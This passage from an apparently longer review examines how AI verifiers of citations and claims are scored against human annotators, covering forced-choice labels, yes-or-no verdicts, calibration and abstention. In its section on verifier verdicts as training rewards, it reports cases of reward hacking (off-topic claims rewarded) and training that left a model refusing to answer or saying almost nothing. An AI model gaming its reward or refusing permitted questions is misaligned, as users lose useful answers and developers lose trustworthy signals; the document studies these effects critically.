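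Forcing annotators to choose one label can make the worse verifier score higher. Suppose 70 of 100 items are clear and 30 have two defensible labels, and the annotators always choose "not supported" for those 30. Verifier A labels all the clear items correctly and identifies both labels as defensible for the other 30, but always chooses "supported" for them. Verifier B gets 20 of the clear items wrong and labels the other 30 "not supported", as the annotators do. Scored against the annotators' labels, A gets 70% and B gets 80%. If any defensible label counts as correct, A gets 100% and B still gets 80%.

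Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on eleven rating tasks, including entailment, factual consistency and toxicity. Each model answered every item ten times in both the forced-choice and response-set formats. The researchers had only forced-choice labels from people, so they simulated people's response sets, varying the probability that an annotator who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one.

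On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Against the simulated response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's consistency with human decisions was 30% worse. In one comparison on SNLI, though, the same model had the best Cohen's kappa and the best estimates of how often a label applied.

How much this matters for judgments of support depends on how often people find two labels defensible. Annotators in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* could mark several entailment labels, but marked only one in 83% of responses. Most of the variation came from people who each chose a single label but disagreed with one another. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of labels, did almost as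 well as response sets until the simulated probability reached 0.2 to 0.3. Simple agreement and kappa did worse even at low probabilities. The problem is therefore probably smaller for entailment than the toxicity result suggests, but it still affects the measures that most studies of verifiers report.

### Ambiguous items and clearly partial ones

Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option where possible, with the instruction to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. This middle label doesn't mean partial support.

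Careful readers can all agree that articles without a date only partly support the claim that India had overtaken China in population by 2021. In the Paddy Power example, no fact is missing, but readers have to decide whether the spokesperson's words amount to an apology. The document backs the claim's other statements, so "no support" is not defensible on either reading. The claim has full support if the words are an apology and partial support if they aren't.

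Averaging hides this difference. If half of the annotators choose full support (1) and half choose no support (0), the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had chosen partial support. Slider ratings that cluster at both ends can likewise average close to 0, a rating that hardly anyone gave.

Disagreement among verifiers doesn't show that an item is ambiguous either. One claim in the video audit said that the nail changes in a genetic disorder mostly affect the thumbnails, "with the severity decreasing with each finger". According to the transcript, the changes become less frequent with each finger. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the claim overstated, GPT-5.2 unverifiable and Grok 4.1 Fast supported. The transcript clearly supports the claim only in part, because it backs the statement about thumbnails but gives no information about severity. The verifiers couldn't choose partial support because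 the audit had no label for it.

Even when an item is clearly partial, the degree can be ambiguous. In *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a person and a model graded 200 answers from 0 to 3. They disagreed mainly over whether an incomplete answer deserved a 1 or a 2, a boundary that Wu and colleagues call "inherently subjective". Two people can agree on which points an answer covers and still disagree on whether those points make up half or most of a complete answer.

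A labelling scheme can separate ambiguous items from partially supported ones by giving disputed items their own label or by allowing more than one label per item. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* explores both approaches for entailment.

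## Whether a yes-or-no verdict solves the problem

If verifiers and people disagree most over the middle label, an obvious remedy is to drop it. Many decisions have only two outcomes, such as whether a reader relies on a citation or checks it, or whether an editor passes a sentence or sends it back. A yes-or-no label fits those decisions, reduces the confusion matrix from nine cells to four, and prevents the verifier from defaulting to the middle label in doubtful cases.

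With a yes-or-no verdict, the verifier has to label each doubtful case "supported" or "not supported". This solves the problem only if people would label those cases the same way.

### Merging the TREC labels

The TREC labels allow a first test of a yes-or-no verdict, because "partial support" can be merged with the label on either side of it. Thakur and colleagues did not publish the figures below, which are calculated from the reconstructed matrix of 6,742 pairs.

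| Labels | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | "Yes" by assessors | "Yes" by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 56% | 0.33 | – | – |
| Full support against the rest | 74% | 0.47 | 41% | 46% |
| Any support against none | 75% | 0.37 | 65% | 82% |

Merging labels can only remove disagreements, so raw agreement can't fall, and kappa is a better measure of whether merging helps. Both ways of merging the labels into a yes-or-no verdict raise kappa, but one raises it much more than the other.

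Where the cut falls also changes how lenient GPT-4o looks. With "full against the rest", it wrongly accepts 1,059 pairs and wrongly rejects 701. With "any against none", it wrongly accepts 1,416, or 61% of the pairs in which the assessors saw no support, and wrongly rejects 289. When GPT-4o chose the partial label and the assessors disagreed, they had usually chosen "no support". These disagreements count as wrong acceptances under the second cut but not under the first, which puts both labels in one class.

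For this verifier and these citations, counting "partial" as a no is safer than counting it as a yes. The assessors would agree with 75% of the conversions to no, compared with 58% of the conversions to yes. Counting "partial" as a yes may be safer for the short facts in the nugget task. On 36 topics in that task, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors about giving full credit, but their rates of giving any credit were closer (46% for GPT-4o and 42% for the assessors).

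Merging also only approximates a real yes-or-no prompt. If GPT-4o had been offered only two labels, it might have split its 2,421 partial pairs between them.

### Spotting a doubtful claim and naming the fault

A verifier may detect that a claim has a problem but misidentify the problem. The legal audit tool in *GANDR* labels each assertion in an AI-written memo as supported, partial, unsupported or miscited (the memo cites the wrong rule). Two law-trained annotators labelled 148 assertions without seeing the tool's verdicts. They chose the same label for 131, which became the reference.

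The tool chose the same label as the annotators for only 46% of these, with a kappa of 0.275. As a simple alarm it did much better. If the last three labels all count as a flag, its precision is 0.80 and its recall 0.88. Those rates imply the following counts:

| | Tool: flagged | Tool: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotators: doubtful** | 77 | 11 | 88 |
| **Annotators: supported** | 19 | 24 | 43 |
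| **Total** | 96 | 35 | 131 |

Kappa for this table is about 0.45. Of the 77 correct flags, only 36 carried the right label. The figures imply that "partial" and "unsupported" together were right for only 21 of 61 assertions. That is worse than "miscited", which the appendix to *GANDR* calls the least reliable label because it was right for 15 of 35.

The definitions probably contributed. One memo stated that a contract does not address ownership of intellectual property, and cited a clause about revenue sharing. The tool chose "unsupported" because the topics didn't match, but "miscited" describes that fault equally well. (No single clause could have supported the statement, since it concerns what the whole contract leaves out.)

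However, the yes-or-no figures overstate the tool's performance. The sample contained 37 assertions from each of the tool's four labels, three of which count as flags, so the tool had flagged three quarters of the sample. A program that flagged every assertion would have an F1 of 0.80 on the agreed set, only slightly below the tool's 0.84. The annotators also doubted 11 of the 35 assertions that the tool had passed. If the tool passed three quarters of all assertions in ordinary use, with the same error rates among passed and flagged assertions, it would catch only about 46% of the doubtful ones.

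### When the disagreement lies elsewhere

Removing a middle label helps only if that label causes the disagreement. The SciHal competition, which had a coarse and a fine version of one task, suggests that the label may not be the cause. *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,592 claims from answers by Scopus AI, Elsevier's research assistant. About 65% of the claims had errors deliberately inserted using a language model. In the coarse version, teams labelled each claim as entailed by the cited abstracts, contradicted by them, or unverifiable. The fine version had eight labels, which separated, for example, wrong numbers from wrong names.

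The best systems reached a weighted F1 (the average over labels, weighted by how common each is) of 0.62 on the coarse task and 0.47 on the fine one. Fewer labels made the task easier for human experts too. On the half of the claims where the first expert had disagreed with a language model, a second expert chose the same coarse label as the first 55% of the time and the same fine label 44% of the time. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.30 and 0.23.

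Going from three labels to two does not continue that trend. Merging "contradicted" and "unverifiable" raises the experts' agreement from 55% to 65%, but kappa stays at 0.30. Only 247 of their 1,108 disagreements were between those two labels. The largest group, 485, was between "entailed" and "contradicted". One likely reason is that SciHal treats overstatements and missing conditions as contradictions, so one expert may accept a claim as a fair summary while another labels it a contradiction. The selection favored hard claims, and the experts would presumably agree more often on the rest.

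Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), whose team won the coarse task, report both kinds of inconsistency in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*. They found nearly identical cases that annotators had labelled "contradicted" in one place and "unverifiable" in another. A yes-or-no scheme would remove that problem. They also found that annotators accepted implied support for some claims but demanded an explicit statement for others. A yes-or-no scheme would not fix this, because a claim with only implied support would get a yes under one standard and a no under the other.

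Splitting claims into parts made this second problem worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.49 with a plain prompt and 0.44 when Schopf and colleagues prompted it to split each claim first. With splitting, it rejected whole claims over one unsupported detail, where the annotators had accepted the general meaning. The winning system from Schopf and colleagues, a group of smaller models trained on SciHal's examples, scored 0.60, probably because it had learned the annotators' habits.

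### Judging with more labels and merging later

A model can choose among several labels even when the final verdict is yes or no. One SciHal team had its model choose among the eight fine labels and then converted the answer into a coarse one. According to Li and colleagues, this worked better than asking for the coarse label directly. The video audit by Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello similarly let its verifiers label a claim overstated or unverifiable, then counted both as unsupported. Of the 46 claims that the second annotator considered unsupported, Gemini 3 Flash missed none and GPT-5.2 missed one.

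A middle label can also keep borderline cases out of the "supported" class. *A²Search* (2025) describes a system that collects alternative answers to ambiguous questions as training data. Its verifiers could label a candidate answer "partially supported", and the system kept only candidates that enough verifiers had labeled fully supported. When three votes were required, people agreed with 96% of the results, and the system kept 9.4% of the candidates. When four were required, agreement rose to 99%, but the system kept only 4.6%.

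Some verifiers use the middle label well. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, automatic labels matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims in a four-label scheme, for a kappa of 0.87. More than a third of those claims were partially supported. In 15 of the 29 mismatches, people had chosen "supported" or "not supported" and the automatic label was "partially supported". Only three mismatches confused "supported" with "not supported". The reward scheme in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), discussed below, has no middle label.

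### Eight verifiers with a yes-or-no prompt

The comparisons so far merge labels after the verdict, but Leung and colleagues gave their eight verifiers a two-label prompt from the start. Their Deep-Research Citation Benchmark consists of one long AI-written report on 25 topics, from Amtrak to black holes, with 624 claim-citation pairs. They altered about 60% of the claims. For example, one altered claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum of terms, while the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. Only 18.4% of the pairs, about 115, are supported according to the reference labels.

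The prompt did not make the verifiers equally strict. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% of the supported citations and GPT-OSS-120B 47%, although their F1 scores were close, at 0.67 and 0.65. Combining the two published measures gives these approximate counts:

| | Called supported | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 165 | 71 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 12 | 54 |

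One verifier calls more than twice as many citations supported as the other does, on the same report and with the same instructions.

Leung and colleagues conclude that verifiers fail mainly by rejecting good citations. That fits most of the verifiers they tested, but GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accepted more citations than the reference labels mark as good, so these three must have wrongly accepted more citations than they wrongly rejected.

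Asking for a yes-or-no verdict also did not always prevent a middle score. To produce the reference labels, a separate panel of six models judged every pair twice, once for support and once for whether the source was relevant. The models disagreed on 378 of these decisions, and a person settled them. In 29% of the 378, at least one model returned 0.5, although the prompts allowed only 1 and 0. Most of the contested decisions concerned relevance, so the rate for support alone could be higher or lower.

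The prompt used by Leung and colleagues has no middle label and assigns a 0 to claims with missing facts. Their code, however, counts any score of 0.5 or more as a pass. If a model used 0.5 to mean partial support, the code changed that verdict to "supported".

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping group, instead settled doubtful cases in the definition by telling its verifier to return 0 if the source contradicts the facts, omits them or leaves them uncertain. This rule is clear, but it makes some results hard to interpret. For reports by GPT-5.4, the share of citations that passed fell from 79% to 17% as the number of searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload. The reports may have contained more errors, but they may also have contained more sentences that combine several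 sources. The verifier judged each citation separately, so the citations in such a sentence would fail even if together they fully supported it. A label for partial support would have distinguished these explanations.

### One set of answers, several unsupported rates

The choice of verifier can change the share of citations judged unsupported by a factor of several. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, applied five verifiers to the same AI-written answers to scientific questions. That share was about 3% with the most lenient verifier and 14% to 18% with the strictest.

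They also tested the verifiers on 208 pairs of claim and passage from SciFact, a dataset with human labels:

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's citation check | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The highest flag rate comes from a small entailment model, an older type of grader. But even verifiers with similar rates may flag different citations. In a sample of 300 cited sentences, AttrScore flagged 13, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa 53, as calculated from the published shares. GPT-4o and DeBERTa shared only 11 flags, so someone who reviewed GPT-4o's flags would miss most of DeBERTa's.

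Goo and colleagues attribute most of the rise in the unsupported rate to false rejections by the strict verifiers. This is plausible, but nobody labelled the answers by hand, so the explanation relies on the SciFact results, which can't apply unchanged to the answers. If DeBERTa had rejected 75% of the supported citations in the answers, as it did on SciFact, the unsupported rate would have been at least 75%, not 18%. The sentences in the answers were probably closer to the wording of their sources than the SciFact claims were.

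Three of the verifiers return a score as well as a verdict, and their scores separated supported from unsupported SciFact claims about equally well. Much of the difference between their verdicts therefore comes from the cutoff each one applies to its score, which users can't see from a yes-or-no answer.

The evidence supplied can affect the verdict as much as the choice of verifier. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked claims from AI-written biographies against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. For models that wrote long answers, the share of claims judged supported fell by about 20 percentage points when the evidence was the Wikipedia article.

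### What a biased verdict would teach another model

Developers also use verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a verifier scores a model's answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. A lenient verifier rewards some unsupported claims, so the model could learn to write the kinds it accepts, such as claims that merely share a topic with their source. The model could learn to hedge or to cite less if the verifier is so strict that it rejects some well-supported claims.

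Leung and colleagues make both arguments but did not train a model. The earlier research they cite is mixed. In one project, training against weak verifiers produced gains that stronger verifiers did not confirm, while in another, a strong model improved substantially under a weaker supervisor.

A worked example shows when strictness would matter. Suppose a model earns 1 for each citation the verifier accepts, loses 1 for each it rejects, and gets 0 for making no cited claim. With the error rates from the citation benchmark, the average rewards are:

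| Verifier | Supported citation | Unsupported citation | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | −0.72 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.06 | −0.95 | 0 |

With either verifier, supported citations receive more reward than unsupported ones. But with GPT-OSS-120B, a well-supported citation receives hardly more reward than staying silent, so the reward does little to encourage the model to offer one. Without the penalty for rejected citations, making a supported claim would always receive more reward than staying silent, so this result depends on the reward formula as well as the verifier.

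*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* proposes a reward of 1 if the evidence supports everything in an answer and 0 otherwise. It argues that a graded reward is complicated to design and that a binary one gives a less noisy signal. But with a binary reward, wrongly rejecting one claim fails the whole answer. If a verifier checked ten supported claims one by one, with independent errors at the rates above, the answer would pass 13% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.2% of the time with GPT-OSS-120B. The reward would therefore favour shorter answers, which would pass more often. A verifier that reads the whole answer at once need not compound its errors this way.

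Measured effects of training come from Amatya and colleagues, who retrained five published methods for making models more factual, all on Llama 3.1 8B. None brought a substantial gain over the untrained model. The rewards did change behaviour in some cases:

- FAITH, whose reward and training examples favour short answers, produced biographies with an average of 0.6 checkable claims. It had the highest share of supported claims on that task, because it said almost nothing.
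- KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. In runs that used the published learning rate or skipped an initial training stage, the model ended up refusing to answer.
- FactGRPO counts a supported claim even if it is off topic, and its reward rose with the number of such claims.

The reward could be exploited, but the figures for the last effect don't show that training taught the model to exploit it. Amatya and colleagues describe the effect as reward hacking, and 36% of FactGRPO's biographies did contain off-topic claims. But that was the low end of the range for all the methods that wrote long answers, which ran from 36% to 46%.

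These results concern the design of rewards and don't isolate the effect of the verifier's strictness, because nobody trained the same model with both a lenient and a strict verifier. The training was also small in scale, with one run per method and, for FactGRPO, a tenth of the original steps. Amatya and colleagues found that the verifier behind their benchmark scores was strict. Where two annotators agreed on a claim, the verifier was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If developers used it as a reward, about a third of its rejections would penalize the model for a supported claim.

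*GANDR* provides the closest measurement of how a strict verifier affects a model's output, though it tests rewriting rather than training. In one version of its legal system, the drafting model had up to three rounds to revise its memo until the verifier passed 95% of the assertions. It missed that threshold in 92.7% of runs. The rewriting made the memos worse, reducing the share with the right conclusion and only valid citations from 70.8% to 48.1%. The standard version accepts a draft once a program has checked its format, and shows the verifier's labels to the reader as advice.

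## Confidence scores and declining to judge

A confidence score can show how sure the verifier was, unlike a yes-or-no verdict or a middle label chosen as a hedge. A low score also gives the verifier a reason to abstain, which means declining to give a verdict and passing the claim to a person.

### Two kinds of calibration

Suppose that people label 100 claims and find 50 fully supported, 30 partially supported and 20 unsupported. Verifier A assigns each label as often as people do, so its label calibration is perfect. But it matches their label on 70 claims and gives 95% confidence every time, which is 25 points too high. Verifier B also matches their label on 70 claims and gives 70% confidence every time, so its confidence calibration is perfect. However, it overuses the middle label, marking 50 claims "partial" instead of 30.

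The usual measure of confidence calibration is the expected calibration error. One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts. Here is an invented example with 100 verdicts:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
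| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

expected calibration error = 0.50 × 0.09 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.085

A verifier with a low calibration error isn't necessarily useful. This verifier is right 77% of the time, so if it stated a confidence of 0.77 for every verdict, its calibration error would be 0, but nobody could tell which verdicts to check. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) trained small classifiers on biomedical claims. One had a calibration error of only 0.036, although it saw no evidence and was right just 59% of the time.

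A second measure, the AUC, measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidence scores would give 0.5, and the example above gives 0.64. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) reports a calibration error of 0.085 and an AUC of 0.69 for GPT-5.5 when it judged answers to medical exam questions from memory.

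### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the verifier for one. This measures the certainty the model states, which tends to be high. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and a model judged which of two stories was more like a third, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The model gave itself a 5 in most cases. In those cases, it agreed with people 97% of the time when they were also fully confident, but only about two thirds of the time when they were least sure.

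Token probabilities are what a model assigns to each possible next word. When the model gives its verdict, they show how strongly it prefers one label. A common summary is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one label has all the probability, 0.38 for probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and 1.10 for an even three-way split. A strong preference can still be wrong, as the relevance graders showed. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning may settle the verdict before the label appears, which pushes the label's probability towards 1. Some commercial services don't disclose token probabilities.

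Repeating the query measures how stable a verdict is. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 judge 300 claims five times each, with the evidence passages in a different order each time. All five verdicts agreed for 200 of the claims. But repetition can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, and it used five times as many tokens as judging each claim once.

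Counting disagreement among different models should catch more errors if the models make different mistakes. In the same study, Qwen 3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B were both wrong on 124 claims, and on 115 of those they gave the same wrong verdict. The two sizes of Qwen shared fewer errors than these two models from different companies did.

These signals can also be combined. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that generates several candidate verdicts for each claim. A simple statistical model, fitted to 10,000 labelled examples, then converts token probabilities, agreement among the candidates and other signals into one probability. This lowered the calibration error on FEVER from 0.031 to 0.013.

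### When to decline

Whether to abstain depends on costs as well as on confidence. If *p* is the probability that a verdict is right, the verifier should abstain when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a review

If an error costs $20 and a human review costs $2, the verifier should abstain whenever *p*, the probability that its verdict is correct, is below 0.90. If wrongly rejecting a good citation costs only $4, the cut-off for "not supported" verdicts drops to 0.50.

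The rule needs true probabilities, so poor calibration leads to bad decisions. In the top bin of the example above, the stated confidence is 0.95, so the expected cost of an error seems to be $1 per claim. That is less than the $2 cost of a review, so the verifier keeps its 50 verdicts. Seven of them are wrong, which costs $140, while reviewing all 50 would have cost $100.

That comparison assumes that reviewers are always right. If they are wrong on 5% of claims, each review costs $2 plus an expected $1 in errors, so reviewing the 50 claims costs $150, slightly more than keeping the verifier's verdicts.

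### Coverage, error and thresholds

Coverage is the share of claims on which the verifier gives a verdict. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually the error rate. In the example, keeping only the top bin gives 50% coverage and a 14% error rate. Adding the middle bin raises coverage to 80% and the error rate to 20%, and keeping all the bins raises them to 100% and 23%.

A set of human-labelled claims can turn this trade-off into a guarantee. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use the following procedure:

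1. Run the verifier on the labelled claims and record its uncertainty about each one.
2. For each possible threshold, count the verdicts it would keep and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true error rate, using a standard formula for proportions (the Clopper–Pearson bound).
4. Choose the threshold that keeps the most verdicts while the upper limit stays below the target.

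The upper limit matters because the observed error rate in a small sample can be well below the true rate. If a threshold keeps 100 verdicts and 5 are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% upper limit is about 10.2%. With 50 errors in 1,000 verdicts, the observed rate is the same, but the upper limit falls to about 6.3%. Bringing the upper limit down to 5% requires at least 59 kept verdicts, even if none are wrong.

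The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and future claims come from the same source as the labelled ones. A threshold set on news articles, for example, carries no guarantee for legal briefs. The proof assumes a threshold fixed in advance, but step 4 tries many and picks the best, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. The limit applies to all kept verdicts together, so if "partially supported" verdicts are rare, most of them could be wrong without exceeding it.

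Badshah and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. The judges decided whether a model's answer was correct, which is not the same as judging support. When a judge was too uncertain, the system searched the web and asked again, and it abstained only if the judge was still uncertain. The table shows the coverage for Qwen3-8B on two datasets, TriviaQA and the harder HotpotQA:

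| Error limit | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 4% |
| 15% | 91% | 49% |
| 20% | 100% | 74% |

A guarantee can therefore be valid and still leave people with nearly all the work. The extra evidence from web search helped a lot, since coverage on HotpotQA at the 20% limit was only 5% without it. The average error rate stayed at or below the target in every test. However, the labels came from another language model that compared each answer with a reference answer, so the limits apply to disagreement with that model rather than with people.

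Conformal prediction, a related method, returns a set of labels instead of abstaining. Suppose 99 claims have human labels and the set should contain the human label 90% of the time. For each claim, the method subtracts the verifier's probability for the human label from 1, and it then takes the 90th smallest result. If that is 0.80, the set for a new claim includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20. A claim with probabilities of 0.35 for full support, 0.50 for partial and 0.15 for none gets the set "full or partial", which at least rules out "none".

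*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes a guarantee on how often the label set contains the human label from a limit on errors among kept verdicts. Suppose 80 of 100 claims get a set with all three labels and 20 get a single label, which is wrong in 10 cases. Across all 100 claims, the sets contain the human label 90% of the time, but half of the single labels are wrong.

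### What abstaining gained in 2026 experiments

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 with search tools and the option to answer "uncertain". On 95 claims, it abstained 6 times and was right on 97.8% of the rest. A simpler version that could search but not abstain was right on 97.9% of all 95. Each version made two errors, so abstaining left six claims for people to check without reducing the number of mistakes. Five of the six abstentions relied on web pages, news or forums, but so did most of the other claims, which weakens Yang's interpretation of the abstentions as caution about weak sources.

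Pavlíček and colleagues controlled the evidence more tightly. Their 300 claims came from professional fact-checks. Each model received the fact-checkers' own evidence mixed with passages about other claims, and could not search. It chose between "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information". In the table, the first three count as decisions:

| Model | Decided | Right when decided | Right overall |
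|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 203 | 75% | 186 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 146 | 81% | 156 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 159 | 76% | 157 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 79 | 72% | 99 |

The smallest model was right on the most claims overall because it decided the most claims. The 27B model decided 57 fewer claims than the 9B model, making 22 fewer wrong decisions and 35 fewer right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a review. If a person reviews every undecided claim and each error costs $20, the 27B model is cheaper when a review costs $6 ($1,484 against $1,582 for all 300 claims), but the 9B model is cheaper when a review costs $10 ($1,970 against $2,100). The comparison may be unfair to the larger models because the researchers developed the prompt using the 9B model and switched off step-by-step reasoning.

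Ranjan and colleagues varied the evidence. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judged about 4,000 answer options to 1,000 medical questions, either from memory or from a written chain of reasoning based on a medical database. They did this once with only "true" and "false" available, and once with "unknown" added. The shares below follow from the published accuracy and coverage:

| Model and evidence | Wrong, forced to decide | Wrong, "unknown" allowed | Answered "unknown" |
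|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, memory | 11.1% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.5, written reasoning | 4.4% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, memory | 15.7% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, written reasoning | 6.3% | 5.8% | 3.6% |

Ranjan and colleagues conclude that abstention becomes more selective when the evidence is structured. The table suggests the opposite. When GPT-5.5 worked from memory, about half of its "unknown" answers replaced an error. When it had the written reasoning, only about one in six did, and the rest replaced right answers. (These are net changes between two runs, so they are approximate.)

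One likely reason is that most answer options are wrong. If the reasoning doesn't mention an option, "unknown" describes the evidence correctly, but the scoring only rewards being right about the option, which "false" usually is.

The researchers also used "unknown" answers as a trigger to look up medical definitions and judge again. This raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 92.0% to 96.2% in a version where it wrote its own reasoning first. Only 1.6 of the 4.2 points came from the 95 options it had first marked "unknown", 64 of which it got right the second time. The other 2.6 points came from options it had already decided. The printed prompt for the second round included an instruction to compare all the options and a statement that exactly one was correct, which probably helped.

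### An unsure verifier or inconclusive evidence?

Many systems use one label for both low confidence and insufficient evidence. Dixit and Pandey's system uses "Uncertain" for claims without enough evidence and also whenever confidence falls below 0.60. Ranjan and colleagues' prompt defines "false" as "contradicted or not supported" and "unknown" as "cannot be inferred confidently", so an option that the evidence doesn't mention fits both definitions.

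Keeping the two apart takes more than better names. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this by removing the fact-checkers' evidence and leaving only the passages about other claims, so that "not enough information" should nearly always be right. The 27B model decided fewer claims than the 9B model both with and without the evidence, but was hardly better at telling the two situations apart. Without the evidence, the 9B model still decided 43 of the 300 claims and the 27B model 21. With the evidence, the 27B model answered "not enough information" 151 times, and the fact-checkers agreed in only 38 of those cases. The 9B model gave that answer 93 times, and they agreed in 33.

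Confidence scores can similarly fail to reveal errors. Dixit and Pandey sorted 250 of their system's errors by cause. Confidence was lowest when the evidence was insufficient or ambiguous, which is encouraging, although a verifier can in principle be very sure that evidence is insufficient. It was highest when the system had retrieved the wrong evidence, often a page about another person or thing with a similar name. The verifier may interpret such a page correctly and be confident in its verdict, even though the verdict on the claim is wrong.

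Disagreement among models doesn't identify inconclusive evidence either. Deka and Singh stress that their label "unaddressed", for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, "is not simply an 'unknown' class". In four of their five sources, the models disagreed most about contradicted claims, not unaddressed ones. However, many of these models were given only the claim, so they had no way to detect that the evidence was inconclusive.

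Models tend to be less certain about items on which people disagree. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three people answered questions about court opinions, and models chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often on questions where the people agreed less. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree with one another much more about texts on which human annotators disagree, and that small changes to the prompt affect most models more on those texts. Neither study examines judgments of whether evidence supports a claim, and both describe averages, so a single abstention doesn't prove that a claim is ambiguous.

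The two can coincide, as they do for one claim in the fact-checking study. The claim says that two named men were jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence describes the crime and the sentence but calls the men only "the pair". The 9B model accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had. The 27B model and Gemma answered "not enough information" because the evidence did not name the men. Careful readers could defend either answer, much as with the document that said only "Richardson". The larger models' label suggests that more evidence is needed, but the question is how much a reader may assume.

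### Reporting a verdict and a confidence score

A verifier could give a verdict on the evidence and, separately, its confidence in that verdict, much as the VeriTrail annotators did. "Insufficient, 95%" would then mean that another source is needed, and "supported, 55%" would mean that a second reader should check the claim, as one should for the bacon claim.

Declining to judge can be made more systematic. *MiniVer-V* (2026) describes a system for checking short videos. The system adds evidence one piece at a time and tests whether it has enough for a verdict. It answers "insufficient" only when it runs out of evidence, so the label describes the evidence collected rather than general uncertainty, though the test can still be wrong.

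Asking the verifier to state a confidence score takes little extra computation, but an AUC of 0.69 means that a wrong verdict would get a higher score than a right one in roughly three out of ten comparisons. Better signals take more computation. In the fact-checking study, one reading took about 3,750 tokens per claim and five readings took about 18,700. Human labels are a further expense, but they are needed to check whether verdicts given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

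Separate outputs still seem worth having, because a single "uncertain" label loses information that no later step can recover. But until someone has compared a model's stated confidence scores with human labels on similar claims, the scores should be used only to decide which claims people review first. They should not be shown to readers as probabilities or used to skip review. If there is no budget for labels, reporting whether several readings agreed is more honest than reporting a percentage.

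Removing the evidence, as Pavlíček and colleagues did, is also an easy way to check whether the verdict and the confidence score are separate. If they are, the verdict should change to "insufficient" and the confidence should stay high. If the confidence drops, the score probably reflects the evidence rather than confidence in the verdict.

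## How to validate a verifier against human annotation

Published agreement figures are a poor guide to how a verifier will perform on new material, because the claims, label definitions and mix of labels all differ. Anyone who plans to rely on a verifier should test it on their own claims. They should measure how often each verdict is right, and how far the share of claims the verifier labels as supported is from the share that human annotators would.

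### Define the labels with examples from the boundaries

Label definitions usually describe typical cases, but people disagree about cases near the boundary between two labels. Each boundary needs a few worked examples, preferably in pairs that differ in one detail. Two versions of the aspirin claim from the clinical study make a good pair, because the claim is partially supported when it includes the starting week and fully supported when the week is left out.

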